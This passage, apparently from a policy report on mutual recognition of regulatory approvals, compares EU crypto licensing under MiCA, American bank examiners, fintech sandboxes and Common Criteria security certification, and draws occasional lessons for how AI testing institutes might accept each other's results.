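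National authorities can also prohibit or restrict a crypto product or service, sometimes before anyone has sold it. According to ESMA's *Article 105 Product intervention*, they must consult other authorities that the measure might significantly affect, and the measure must not discriminate against services from other member states. France could therefore ban a dangerous product, but the ban would have to apply to every seller, not just firms with Maltese licences.

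Neither power clearly covers cases where a host state thinks the home authority approved a firm too easily. Article 102 concerns irregularities in what the firm does, so a host state that distrusts the original assessment may have to wait until something goes wrong. Waiting may be tolerable for an exchange, because a regulator can stop it from taking on new customers, but less so for an open-weight AI model.

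### ESMA's review of a Maltese licence

Malta set out to attract crypto firms years before MiCA. Christopher Buttigieg, the chief supervision officer of the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA), told BusinessNow.mt that in 2017 the government wanted to make blockchain another pillar of the economy. The MFSA's board advised it to regulate the sector, and Malta introduced its own licensing law in 2018. More than 180 companies registered there at first, but only 13 obtained a licence under that law. Buttigieg presented this as a clean-up. The figures suggest that Malta turned some business away, although they don't separate the firms it refused from those that left without applying.

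Malta issued its first MiCA licences, to the exchanges OKX and Crypto.com, on 27 January 2025, according to CoinGeek's *EU regulatory review criticizes Malta MiCA licensing process*. The licensing rules had been in force for four weeks. On 31 January, ESMA (2025) published a briefing for national authorities on how to assess applicants. It hoped the briefing would align their practices and prevent regulatory arbitrage.

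In April ESMA's board decided to review how Malta had licensed and begun to supervise one firm, which ESMA did not name. The reviewers came from ESMA, the European Banking Authority and national regulators. ESMA published an executive summary of their report on 10 July 2025.

Malta's staffing and expertise fully met the reviewers' expectations, and the reviewers praised its recruitment of crypto specialists and its cooperation with other authorities. Its supervision of the firm after licensing largely met expectations, and the reviewers found its response to certain events "largely appropriate and proportionate". Its licensing process only partly met expectations.

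Cryptonewz's *Europe’s Financial Watchdog Probes Malta Over Fast-Track MiCA Authorizations* (2025) quotes the reviewers' criticism. When Malta granted the licence, the firm still had material problems to fix, including some from earlier enforcement cases, and other cases against it were pending. Malta had considered this history but given it too little weight. The reviewers also found no evidence that Malta had adequately assessed several important matters, including the firm's growth plans, conflicts of interest, governance and some of its money-laundering controls. They could not see why Malta had not made the firm correct its main deficiencies before the licence took effect.

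This last criticism matters most for mutual recognition. A firm has a strong reason to cooperate while it is applying for a licence valid in all 27 member states. Once the firm has the licence, its regulator must rely on inspections and penalties, and the other 26 states have only the limited powers described above. Hogan Lovells' *MICA CASP authorisations* calls the application the national authority's key opportunity to assess a firm.

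Press coverage of the review discussed OKX, which had disclosed a settlement of about $500 million with the US Department of Justice soon after its initial approval in Malta. OKX did not confirm that the review concerned it, and the MFSA would not comment on individual companies. Cointelegraph's *Malta’s MiCA licensing comes under scrutiny from EU regulator* reports that Malta's anti-money-laundering unit fined OKX's European company $1.2 million in April 2025 for violations dating back to 2023. Whichever firm it was, its customers could not learn from the published summary that ESMA's review concerned their exchange.

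The MFSA (2025) welcomed the review and emphasised its overall finding that Malta was largely meeting expectations. The regulator said that seven years of experience with similar rules had let it process applications efficiently. This is a reasonable explanation for some of the speed, since an authority already has information about a firm it supervises. It is less persuasive for the firm that ESMA examined, because the reviewers thought Malta had made too little use of what it already knew. Buttigieg promised to carry out all the recommendations by the end of September and asked the MFSA's internal auditors to check.

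The MFSA's chief executive also trusted that the review would reassure firms considering a Maltese licence, and Buttigieg expected the reforms to make Malta better at attracting companies as well as supervising them. Marquez and Dell'Ariccia's model of competing supervisors assumes that supervisors have a similar mixture of aims. In Malta's case, the wish to attract firms may also have encouraged reform, because a licence that other countries distrust is less attractive to firms.

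The review is good evidence that Malta's authority licensed one firm too quickly, but only weak evidence that Malta was more lenient than other countries, because ESMA did not examine a German or Dutch licence in the same way. ESMA addressed its recommendations to every national authority, which suggests that it did not think the weaknesses were unique to Malta.

ESMA's review also came late. Malta must have granted the licence before ESMA decided in April to review it, so the firm could have operated across the EU for at least two months before the findings appeared. Nathan Catania, a partner at the consultancy XReg, told Cointelegraph that he did not expect anyone to revoke or reassess a licence because of the report.

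### France threatens to refuse a passport

On 15 September 2025 the French, Austrian and Italian market regulators (AMF, FMA and Consob) proposed in *European Crypto-Asset Markets’ Framework* that ESMA should license, supervise and sanction the most important crypto firms directly. They accepted that a company may legitimately serve all of Europe from one country. But they thought this encouraged competition between regulators, and that efforts to align national supervision had quickly reached their limits.

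Marie-Anne Barbat-Layani, president of the French regulator, the AMF, told Reuters that crypto platforms were looking for "a weak link" that would license them on easier terms, and that France might refuse to honour another state's licence (*France aims to restrict crypto license 'passporting' in EU regulatory showdown*, 2025). She compared refusing to an "atomic weapon" because it would be legally complex and a bad signal for the single market.

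Barbat-Layani did not name a firm that had shopped for a licence or explain the legal basis for a refusal. The three regulators' paper gave no examples of authorities that had interpreted the rules differently. Under Article 102, France would need evidence of irregularities in a firm's business and would have to let the home authority respond first. France would find it hard to use that procedure to refuse a firm on its first day in the country.

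Even so, the threat could affect where firms apply. A firm that expects France to challenge a lenient authority's licence has less reason to seek one, particularly if it wants French customers. The threat works best if France rarely carries it out. If every host state refused licences it disliked, firms would have to satisfy each regulator separately, much as they do under GFIN, and the passport would lose its main benefit.

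France also had an interest in the outcome. ESMA is based in Paris, and Reuters noted that France had long wanted to give the agency more power. That is a reason to ask for more evidence than Barbat-Layani offered, though it does not make the complaint wrong.

### The proposal to move supervision to ESMA

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed transferring supervision of crypto firms to ESMA, as part of a larger package on financial markets. A year later the proposal was still not law, and the main participants disagreed about how many firms the transfer should cover.

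| Who | When | Crypto firms that ESMA would supervise |
|---|---|---|
| French, Austrian and Italian regulators | September 2025 | Significant firms, and others case by case |
| European Commission | December 2025 | All |
| Council (member states' governments) | October 2026 | At first, only the most significant cross-border firms |
| European Parliament's economic committee | December 2026 | Significant firms |

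The governments' position, described in The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026), would also give ESMA a full-time executive board, with a chair and five independent members, to decide on the companies ESMA supervises directly. National regulators would keep a separate board for rules, strategy and budget. This would reduce their influence over individual cases, where they might otherwise defend firms from their own countries.

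In its financial stability review of 18 November, the European Central Bank backed the transfer of licensing, supervision and sanctions, according to CryptoDesk's *La BCE veut placer les grandes plateformes crypto sous la supervision* (2026). On 7 December the Parliament's economic committee voted 38 to 8 for the main regulation in the package. National authorities would keep some duties while ESMA built up its capacity, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back tighter EU-wide market rules, eyeing securities supervision changes* (2026). The Parliament and the Council still had to negotiate a final text. In September, Cyprus Mail's *EU launches consultation on future of crypto regulation* (2026) reported that the Commission had opened a wider consultation on whether MiCA was still fit for purpose.

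Reuters reported resistance from some member states in 2025 without naming them or giving their reasons. Opponents could argue that national authorities already know the firms, and ESMA's own reviewers rated Malta's expertise highly. A central supervisor would have to get to know several hundred firms equally well, and the committee's transitional arrangement allows time for this. Opponents could also argue that closer cooperation would be enough. Buttigieg, speaking about cooperation in general rather than the transfer to ESMA, said that aligning supervision builds trust between regulators and that talking directly often resolves a concern.

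Luxembourg, where the American exchange Coinbase has its licence, accepted the governments' compromise in October, according to Tageblatt's *Kapitalmarktunion* (2026). The compromise's narrower scope may have helped, since it would leave smaller crypto firms with their national supervisors, at least at first. These firms probably need less cross-border supervision, but their licences also attract the least attention from other countries and are just as valid across the EU as Coinbase's.

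The error rates from the five-state example show why some people favour centralisation. If each of 27 authorities independently had a 10% chance of wrongly licensing an unsuitable firm, a firm that applied to all of them would have a 94% chance of getting at least one licence. With one central authority of the same quality, the chance would be 10%. The true difference must be far smaller because real firms don't make 27 applications, but a firm that knows which authority is lenient needs to apply only to that one.

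Centralisation would also remove little double-checking, because host states don't repeat the home state's assessment now. But the EU would lose the ability to compare supervisors. ESMA's reviewers could judge Malta's regulator against what they expected of a national authority, whereas a single supervisor's mistakes might be harder to spot.

### Do the licence counts show forum shopping?

Many crypto licences have gone to firms in larger EU countries, not just to those in small countries that want crypto business. CoinGeek's count in mid-2025 put Germany first with 12 and the Netherlands second with 11, ahead of Malta with five. (Malta's own register listed four on 10 July, according to Cointelegraph.) Press counts in late June 2026 gave 244 licensed firms in the EU, including 57 in Germany. Germany therefore had 23% of the licences and about 19% of the EU's population, roughly what one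 would expect if firms applied where they already did business.

Differing national deadlines complicate this comparison. Firms that already operated lawfully under national rules could continue without a MiCA licence for up to 18 months, but each state could choose a shorter period. Germany's ended in December 2025, while PwC Legal's *After the MiCAR cliff edge* (2026) gives 1 July 2026 as the last date anywhere in the EU. German firms therefore had to obtain licences earlier than many competitors, which would have raised Germany's share in June. By mid-September the press count for the whole EU had reached 349, up 43% in under three months. Some of that growth may come from late decisions on applications made before the deadline.

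Malta has fewer than 600,000 inhabitants, so its four or five licences in mid-2025 gave it roughly 50 to 60 times as many per person as Germany. But any small country with a large financial industry would have a high figure, and Malta had regulated crypto firms for longer than most countries.

Counting licences also gives a local broker the same weight as a global exchange. The French, Austrian and Italian regulators cite a 2024 ESMA report which found that the ten largest platforms handled 90% of crypto trading worldwide. If trading in the EU is roughly as concentrated, a handful of licences matter far more than the other 300 or so.

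Several of the best-known exchanges chose small countries. Cointelegraph's list of Maltese licence holders in July 2025 included Crypto.com, OKX and Bitpanda. Gemini was not on that list but had a Maltese licence by mid-September, according to Reuters, so ESMA's criticism evidently did not deter it. Coinbase chose Luxembourg. Malta and Luxembourg together have about 0.3% of the EU's population. If an exchange uses either country's licence to serve the whole EU, nearly all its potential customers will live in countries whose regulators did not assess it.

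This pattern fits the forum-shopping claim better than the total number of licences does, but it also fits other explanations. Malta's 2018 law resembled MiCA, so firms that already complied with it had less to change. They may also have wanted a supervisor who understood their business, or a quick answer, without expecting a lower standard. A quick answer from an experienced regulator would benefit everyone. ESMA's review shows that Malta licensed at least one firm too quickly, but not that the firm chose Malta for that reason.

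As with GFIN, records of refusals would be a better test of forum shopping. If firms that had failed or withdrawn in one country tended to obtain licences in the same few others, that would be strong evidence of it. Two early cases to follow are Fuse Loyalty and BigeDirect. Vixio's *Denmark’s Rejection of CASP Licence Applications Sets a Standard for MiCA* reports that the Danish regulator refused both firms licences. They had been operating under Denmark's transitional rules and had to stop at once. The regulator was not convinced that BigeDirect's managers made their decisions in Denmark or wanted to run the company from there.

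### What the common rulebook changed

MiCA removed the simplest kind of arbitrage, in which a crypto firm based itself in a member state with few rules of its own. Since July 2026, firms have needed a licence to serve EU customers, except in narrow cases where the customer approaches a foreign firm first. Licensed firms must also have an office and real management in the EU, which makes it harder to run a European business through a shell company.

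But authorities can disagree about what the same words require. Article 59 requires a firm's effective management to be somewhere in the EU. In Vixio's account of the BigeDirect case, the firm needed its effective management in the country where it applied. On that reading, a company with its managers in Warsaw could not use a Danish licence, though another authority might allow it. Such a disagreement could determine where a firm applies, even though it has nothing to do with leniency towards risky products. American banking has a similar problem with examiners who apply the same rules inconsistently.

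A common rulebook can also prevent a member state from setting stricter requirements. A 2019 French law allowed the AMF to require an independent cybersecurity audit from crypto firms. The Commission took the view that MiCA does not let authorities demand cybersecurity certification before granting a licence, so France cannot require the audit at that stage, even from firms it supervises. The French, Austrian and Italian regulators now want to amend MiCA to make an audit compulsory for every applicant in the EU.

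Some of the arbitrage has moved outside the EU. According to the three regulators, some global platforms reach European customers through a licensed broker that only passes orders to an exchange outside the EU. The important decisions are then made where EU authorities have little access to data, and customers may lose MiCA's protections against market abuse and cyberattacks. Moving the broker's supervision to ESMA would not by itself give EU authorities power over the foreign exchange, so the regulators also want brokers to use only platforms subject to MiCA or equivalent rules.

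AI testers applying a common rule would have even more room to disagree than crypto regulators do. A crypto regulator can check whether a firm has a director in the EU or has settled an enforcement case. A rule that a model must have adequate safeguards against misuse would leave each institute to decide how many weeks to spend trying to break them, how skilled an attacker to assume and how many failures to accept. If one institute's pass were valid everywhere, developers would care about those decisions at least as much as about the wording of the rule.

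## American lenders and their supervisors

ESMA had no second authority's assessment to compare with Malta's. In American banking, state and federal examiners take turns inspecting the same banks under the same rules, so researchers can measure how differently two supervisors judge the same firm. The American evidence also covers how lenders respond, including a mortgage company that changed its supervisor and a market that moved towards lenders outside banking supervision.

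### Two examiners for one bank

An American bank can get its charter, or licence, from the federal government or from a state. The state's banking department and a federal agency both supervise a state-chartered bank. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve for banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for the rest. Both supervisors could once examine a bank in the same year. The Riegle Act of 1994 reduced this burden by letting a state examination replace a federal one. Since then, state and federal examiners have taken turns at most healthy state-chartered banks, with an examination every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks.

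Federal agencies rely on state examinations only to a limited extent. Each agency decides for itself whether a state's reports are acceptable, considering the state banking department's budget and accreditation, and still carries out every second examination.

Supervisors are normally hard to compare because banks choose their charters. If state-chartered banks have better ratings, their examiners may be lenient, or the banks may be sounder. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem by comparing the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same bank as they took turns examining it. The schedule determines whose turn it is, so a bank can't arrange a state visit when its loans go bad, and there is no reason its health should be worse each time the federal examiners arrive. A steady difference between the two sets of ratings must therefore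 come from the examiners or from the bank's reaction to them.

The study covers examinations from 1996 to 2010. Each produced a rating from 1 (best) to 5, based on capital, loan quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A poor rating can raise a bank's deposit insurance premiums and block a merger.

When a bank's examiner changed from state to federal, its rating worsened by about a third of the standard deviation in a bank's own ratings over time. The gap was widest for the management rating, which depends most on the examiner's judgment. If both kinds of examiner were equally strict, each would account for about half of the upgrades and half of the downgrades.

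| Banks examined in turn by the state and | Federal share of downgrades | Federal share of upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| the Federal Reserve | 73% | 35% |
| the FDIC | 60% | 46% |
| either agency (all banks) | 62% | 45% |

The paper's abstract says federal examiners downgraded banks "almost twice as frequently" as state examiners, although 62% against 38% is closer to 1.6 times. State examiners also reversed some of the downgrades. On average, a bank's rating worsened after a federal visit and recovered after the next state visit. Federal and state supervisors had begun coordinating in the 1980s to share examination results, but this evidently did not align their standards.

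The measured gap may be too small or too large. Banks started adjusting their books in the two quarters before a federal visit, which would hide part of the difference. But federal examiners may have been harsher because they expected state examiners to be lenient the next time. The figures come from a system in which the two take turns, and either might behave differently as the only supervisor.

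Most of these banks were small, with average assets of $95 million in the FDIC group and $160 million in the Federal Reserve group at the start of the study. The rotation included only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination. But Amit Seru, one of the economists who ran the study, told American Banker (*Are State Regulators Too Lax?*) that the results held when the data included banks with the worst ratings.

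### Were the state examiners too lenient?

Because a gap between two examiners' ratings doesn't show which of them is right, Agarwal and colleagues checked what happened to the banks later. When the past gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was one standard deviation wider, the bank was 40% more likely to become a "problem bank", rated 4 or 5. This held after they accounted for the bank's average past rating and for how much its examiners disagreed in either direction. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures, and their banks had repaid less of the government's bailout money.

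This suggests that state examiners were missing or tolerating real problems, but it doesn't prove that their leniency caused the failures. A weak local economy harms banks and, the study found, also makes state examiners more lenient. Agarwal and colleagues wrote in the 2013 version that inconsistent supervision "adversely impacts" the effectiveness of regulation, but in the published version (2014) they wrote more cautiously that it "may" do so.

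The most useful result for mutual recognition comes from the introduction of the rotation. Agarwal and colleagues compared state-chartered banks over the eight quarters before and after the change with similar national banks and thrifts (savings banks that specialise in home loans), whose supervision had stayed much the same. Once state examinations began to replace some federal ones, the state-chartered banks received better ratings, reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less capital. The reform also reduced their expenses somewhat. Agarwal and colleagues had to assume that the stricter examiner's view had prevailed when both examined the banks every year. If so, accepting the state's work made supervision more lenient overall, even though the federal agencies kept half of the examinations.

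The main reason for the leniency appears to be concern for the local economy. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between federal and state ratings was about 50% wider. States were also more lenient if they spent less on training examiners, or if their examiners moved to jobs in finance less often, which the researchers took as a sign of lower skill. They found no support for the theories that corruption explains the leniency or that examiners go easy on banks that might later hire them. An honest supervisor can therefore still be systematically lenient, because it cares about local jobs or can't afford good staff.

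States with more lenient examiners gained more banks, both newly founded and relocated, which suggests that banks noticed the leniency. But a growing state might attract banks for other reasons, and few existing banks in the study changed their charter or moved. The evidence of forum shopping is therefore stronger for firms choosing where to start than for established ones.

### Countrywide changes its supervisor

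Countrywide Financial, a large Californian mortgage lender, changed regulators in 2007. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had supervised its national bank, and the Federal Reserve had overseen the parent company. Countrywide applied to turn the bank into a thrift, which would put both companies under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS).

On 5 March 2007, the OTS announced that it had approved Countrywide's application to become a thrift (*OTS Approves Countrywide Application*, 2007). The new thrift would keep its existing offices and main lines of business. The change closely matches the definition of regulatory arbitrage if its purpose was to get lighter supervision, but people disagree about whether it was.

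Countrywide justified the conversion on grounds of efficiency, saying it was better placed to grow as a savings institution with a single primary regulator (*Countrywide Plans Thrift Conversion*, National Mortgage News). When the approval came, its chairman, Angelo Mozilo, said the new charter matched the company's supervision to its strategy, which centred on home loans (*Countrywide Thrift Conversion OK'd*).

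Others thought Countrywide wanted an easier regulator. HousingWire's *Countrywide's Move to Thrift Underscores Expected Impact of Industry Regulation* cited a press report that the OTS supervised more gently and required less capital. Agarwal and colleagues cite a more specific account from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official inquiry into the 2008 crisis. The commission said the OCC had been examining Countrywide's property appraisals more closely, and the Federal Reserve disliked its option adjustable-rate mortgages, which let borrowers choose low monthly payments at first.

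The two explanations are compatible, since one regulator may be more efficient to deal with than two and also less demanding. But efficiency is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the commission's account describes particular disputes with the old supervisors that Countrywide's public statements do not address. The alternating-examiner study does not establish whether the OTS was more lenient than the OCC. Its estimates for those two agencies became statistically insignificant once the researchers adjusted for differences between banks and over time, and they drew no conclusion from them.

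Countrywide had notified the OTS, the OCC and the Federal Reserve of the switch, so its old supervisors had a chance to warn the new one. A rule requiring testers to tell each other about applicants would not by itself have stopped a move like this, because the OTS could still have approved it.

The OTS also had a financial reason to welcome Countrywide because, like the OCC, it depended on fees from the institutions it supervised. The Center for Responsible Lending argued in *Neglect and Inaction* that both agencies had come to see banks as customers and avoided actions that might drive them to a rival regulator. The alternating-examiner study provides some indirect support for this, as it found that fee-funded state supervisors were especially lenient towards large banks, which pay the most. However, large banks also employ more people and are harder to examine, so fees may not explain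 this leniency.

Countrywide's troubles are weak evidence against the OTS. In June 2008, only 15 months after Countrywide switched to OTS supervision, the Federal Reserve Board issued its order on Bank of America's application to buy the company. Many of the loans that harmed Countrywide must have been made before the switch.

Washington Mutual, a $300 billion thrift that failed in September 2008, better shows the danger of letting one supervisor decide while another bears the cost. The Office of Thrift Supervision was its main regulator, but the FDIC insured its deposits. Agarwal and colleagues cite a congressional investigation that blamed the failure largely on delays caused by the two agencies' inconsistent oversight. If JPMorgan Chase had not taken over the assets, the failure would have emptied the deposit insurance fund. A host state that must accept a foreign test result is in a similar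 position to the FDIC, since it may be harmed by a decision it didn't make.

Congress abolished the OTS after the crisis, and the OCC took over some of its functions under the 2011 rule *Office of Thrift Supervision Integration; Dodd-Frank Act Implementation*. Many small banks reportedly then switched from federal to state charters. Closing a lenient regulator may therefore lead some firms to move to another, though these banks may have switched for other reasons, such as lower fees.

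### Lending that moved outside the banks

Many mortgage lenders avoid most banking rules because they take no deposits. Economists call them shadow banks. Their share of new American home loans more than doubled between 2007 and 2017, according to Seru's *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks* (2019). Stricter rules for banks could explain this growth, but so could better technology, since some of the new lenders handled the whole application online.

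In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues separated the two causes in three steps. They first compared counties where banks were under more or less regulatory pressure. In an early version of the study, shadow banks gained about 6.5 percentage points more market share in a county whose banks had average exposure to lawsuits over the financial crisis than in a county with no exposure. The estimate falls to about 2.3 points after accounting for the local market share of big banks, so part of the larger figure may reflect big banks retreating for other reasons.

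They then compared online shadow banks with conventional shadow banks. Both face similar rules, so differences between them should come mainly from technology. The online lenders charged 0.10 to 0.12 percentage points more interest than banks, which suggests that borrowers were paying for convenience.

Finally, Buchak and colleagues built a model of how borrowers choose lenders and how lenders enter markets. They ran it without the new regulation, without the online lenders and without either, and compared the results with what had happened. In a 2017 draft, they attributed about 55% of shadow banks' growth to regulation and 35% to technology; in the version published in 2018, the shares were roughly 60% and 30%. The ranking is more reliable than the exact split, because the model's measure of regulatory burden is calibrated and could include other pressures on banks.

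Seru describes similar findings for other loans. The non-bank share of large corporate loans funded by several lenders rose from about 20% in 1992 to 70% in 2014, and non-banks took over lending particularly where banks faced higher capital requirements. Seru also cites Tang (2018), which found that the online lender LendingClub gained more business in areas where a 2010 accounting change had made banks tighten their lending.

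Most of this differs from what Countrywide did. Setting up a non-bank to make the same loans is regulatory arbitrage, but business can also shift without any firm moving, when borrowers go to lenders the rules never covered. Similarly, strict tests that cover only some AI developers could send users to the others.

Lighter rules for one group can also affect firms still under the stricter ones. *Mortgage Companies and Regulatory Arbitrage* found that before the 2007 housing collapse, the difference between the rules for banks and those for mortgage companies changed how regulated lenders behaved too, and contributed to worse lending standards.

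The harm from the later shift is less clear. In the study by Buchak and colleagues, shadow banks' loans were only 0.02% to 0.04% more likely to default. But these lenders sold most of their loans, and they made about three-quarters of the loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a high-risk part of the market. If the loans had defaulted, taxpayers would have borne much of the loss.

### What a place in a sandbox is worth

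Firms may also seek out a supervisor because its approval helps them raise money. The best-studied example is the British FCA's domestic sandbox, which accepted 118 of 375 applicants in five groups between 2016 and 2019. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), a Bank for International Settlements study, followed 56 of these firms in its main analysis and compared those already in the sandbox with those that would enter later.

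After entering the FCA's sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital, or roughly $700,000, over two years. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, from an average of 6.1%. The effect was larger for small and young firms, and for investors who were foreign or new to the firm. These investors know least about a company, so the FCA's involvement may have reassured them. Comparing sandbox firms with similar firms outside the sandbox gave almost the same increase.

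Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge that firms did not enter the sandbox at random. A firm might apply just as its product becomes attractive to investors, or delay raising money until it has been admitted. The FCA also doesn't publish the names of rejected firms, so the researchers could not compare firms that narrowly got in with those that just missed out.

*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found that firms in the FCA's sandbox did better than matched firms outside it, but no better after taking part than before. This suggests that the FCA picked stronger firms or that stronger firms applied, rather than that the sandbox helped them. The study was small, with 38 matched pairs in its fundraising analysis, so it may have missed a modest benefit. It also found that when one start-up entered the sandbox, other start-ups in the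 same industry raised more money.

The reason for the funding gap matters for forum shopping. If investors value the sandbox because the FCA turns away two applicants in three, a regulator that admitted everyone would have less to offer. If firms gain mainly from free advice and an easier route to a licence, a lenient regulator could attract them just as well. Neither study compares sandboxes in different countries, so neither can show whether selectivity or practical help draws firms across borders.

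Cornelli and colleagues found that 75% of sandbox firms were still operating in early 2022, compared with about 60% of similar firms outside the sandbox. These survival rates don't measure whether customers were safer, since a company can survive while selling a harmful product. The researchers considered it too early to judge the effects on consumers.

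## IT security certificates and aircraft approvals accepted abroad

Financial supervisors mostly judge companies, whereas an AI institute judges a product by technical tests. Governments have accepted each other's technical tests for decades in IT security and aviation. A ministry that buys a firewall may rely on tests by a laboratory on another continent, and an airline may fly a jet that its own country's engineers have hardly examined. Reliance on foreign aircraft approvals came under severe strain in 2018 and 2019, when two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

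### How a product gets a Common Criteria certificate

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. A vendor writes a "security target", which sets out what the product protects and how. A licensed laboratory, which the vendor chooses and pays, checks the product against that document. A national certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Patel (2026), who used to evaluate products at an American laboratory, writes in *SoK* that the process takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

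Under an earlier American system, government engineers examined products, which often took two or three years. European governments left all but the highest levels of evaluation to commercial laboratories. *Certification and Evaluation* (Anderson and Fuloria, 2009) describes how the European model prevailed after the Cold War.

Many certificates carry an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7. The level measures how deeply the laboratory examined the product, not how many protections the product has. At EAL2 the laboratory works mainly from design documents and tests, while at EAL4 it also examines source code. Evaluators can instead use a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product, such as network devices. The United States has dropped the levels and requires products to match a profile exactly, but much of the world still uses them.

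Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) accept each other's certificates within agreed limits. The arrangement had 36 members in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events* page, but only some issue certificates (18 did in March 2023). All five countries that joined between December 2024 and August 2025 did so as "consumers", which accept certificates without issuing any. The UK became a consumer in 2019. Its cyber security agency saw little demand for certification and thought evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant.

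Accepting foreign certificates saves small countries the cost of a testing programme, but a country that certifies nothing itself may find it harder to tell which ones to trust.

Recognition doesn't oblige anyone to buy the product. A member can refuse to accept a certificate for systems that handle classified information, and governments can set stricter rules for their own purchases. American agencies, for example, need products for national security systems to be certified against American-approved profiles.

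The certificate and a summary report are public, but the laboratory's detailed technical report is not. Patel points out that a buyer therefore can't see how thoroughly the laboratory tested each function. Foreign governments that rely on the published documents have the same problem.

### Why the members narrowed recognition in 2014

Members used to recognise each other's certificates up to EAL4. Since the 2014 revision they have recognised them only up to EAL2, unless the evaluation follows a "collaborative" protection profile that governments, vendors and laboratories have written together. The arrangement's management committee had agreed on this direction in Paris in 2012. The CCRA's vision statement (2012) says the joint profiles would help to achieve "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results".

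Results are hard to compare when they depend on an evaluator's judgment. A profile can require every laboratory to offer a device one encryption method at a time and record which ones it accepts, but it cannot prescribe the steps for finding an unknown flaw. Patel explains that the depth of that search depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. The 2014 rule lets members recognise more when they share a detailed method than when they have to trust the judgment of evaluators they don't know.

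Two countries objected to the EAL2 limit in 2012. Vendors also had reason to dislike it, since a more thorough evaluation at home would no longer earn extra recognition abroad. Progress on the collaborative profiles was slow at first. In August 2013, the testing laboratory company atsec counted 119 protection profiles on the official website, none of them collaborative (atsec, 2013).

The same company thought the arrangement's deeper problem was that it had never specified how competent national schemes and laboratories must be, or set up enough oversight to make their results comparable. If so, the members dealt with uneven testing by recognising less of it, which is easier than raising the standard of the weakest laboratories. As a laboratory, the company has a commercial interest in these rules, but its complaint is consistent with the governments' decision.

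AI institutes could divide their work in a similar way. They could accept each other's results on a fixed set of tests with agreed scoring, while keeping the right to repeat the open-ended tests, in which experts try to break a model's safeguards.

### How members check each other

Members also audit one another's schemes, without having to repeat every product test. Before a new national scheme can issue recognised certificates, experts from other schemes watch it carry out a real certification. They repeat such assessments at least every five years.

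Peer audits leave room for national differences. *A survey on common criteria (CC) evaluating schemes for security assessment* (Fatima et al., 2021) compared the procedures of four countries. Singapore required a new search for vulnerabilities if the last one was more than six months old when the laboratory submitted its report. The Dutch scheme did no periodic audits after issuing a certificate and reviewed it only if someone complained. These differences affect how much assurance a certificate provides, even when every scheme follows the common standard.

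### Do vendors shop for an easy laboratory?

A vendor can choose both the laboratory and the country that certifies its product, so forum shopping should be easy. Anderson and Fuloria warned that certifiers who compete for customers will lower their standards, and gave an example in which a government chose the laboratory. In the late 1990s, Britain and Germany thought that French proposals for digital tachographs, which record truck drivers' hours, were insecure. France wrote a protection profile that suited its own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. Britain gave way rather than cast doubt on a laboratory it had licensed.

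This account of a single episode comes from two critics, but it shows how a licensing authority can become reluctant to question its own testers. Anderson and Fuloria also knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence, even after flaws emerged in products it had evaluated.

The UK Certification Body had already replied to similar criticism made in a 2007 draft by Anderson and two colleagues. It agreed that competition could cause a race to the bottom without outside control, but said that certification bodies existed to prevent this. A single body reviewed the work of all the British laboratories, and other countries' schemes regularly assessed that body. Withdrawing a licence was a last resort, so the lack of withdrawals might mean that milder measures worked.

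Both readings fit the absence of withdrawals. Counts of warnings, repeated tests and failed evaluations would help decide between them. Without such figures, a laboratory has little reason to believe its licence is ever at risk.

The dispute arose from research on the terminals where shoppers enter their card PINs. The banking industry described them as "Common Criteria Evaluated", and the relevant profile required that tampering with one cost at least $25,000. Researchers tampered with them by pushing a paperclip through a small hole in the case. A laboratory had evaluated the terminals, but no certification body had reviewed its work, and the banks' trade association kept the report and the laboratory's name confidential. The British authority said it knew nothing about the devices. AI developers might similarly present a government institute's test as an approval unless the institute controls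 how they describe the test.

atsec's *Vendor Viewpoints (from a Lab)* (2013) gives the vendors' side. Time was high on their list, because a late certificate delays sales. But one vendor took a harder route because its customers wanted a particular assurance level. Another had a product evaluated in one place and obtained two certificates, since one scheme demanded an exact match with a profile and the other allowed more. Vendors also expected that only the American rules would be acceptable to buyers, and this influenced where they applied.

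These are a few unnamed customers of one laboratory, so they can't show how often applicants choose a lenient certifier. They do support Lerner and Tirole's point that applicants care about who will believe a certificate. The US government, a powerful buyer, limited the value of easily obtained certificates even though they were formally valid across the arrangement.

### Flaws in certified products

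*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) automatically matched the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates with a public database of vulnerabilities. Some security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. Certification may therefore improve security somewhat, though the association may also arise because careful vendors choose demanding requirements.

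High assurance levels have not prevented serious failures. One of the best known is ROCA, a weakness that let attackers work out the secret keys generated by certain chips. Laboratories had evaluated some of these chips at high levels. Researchers told the manufacturer in February 2017, but the warning crossed borders much more slowly than the certificates had. Estonia, which had put the chips in about 750,000 identity cards, heard of the problem only at the end of August, from the researchers.

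### The EU's own certification scheme

The EU now has its own scheme, the EUCC, which uses the Common Criteria standard. Certification bodies have been able to issue EUCC certificates since February 2025, and the certificates are valid in every member state. The EU based the scheme on an older agreement between European governments, which recognised higher assurance levels for products such as smartcards than the worldwide arrangement did. The EUCC has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", and certifiers working at the high level must undergo peer assessment at least every five years.

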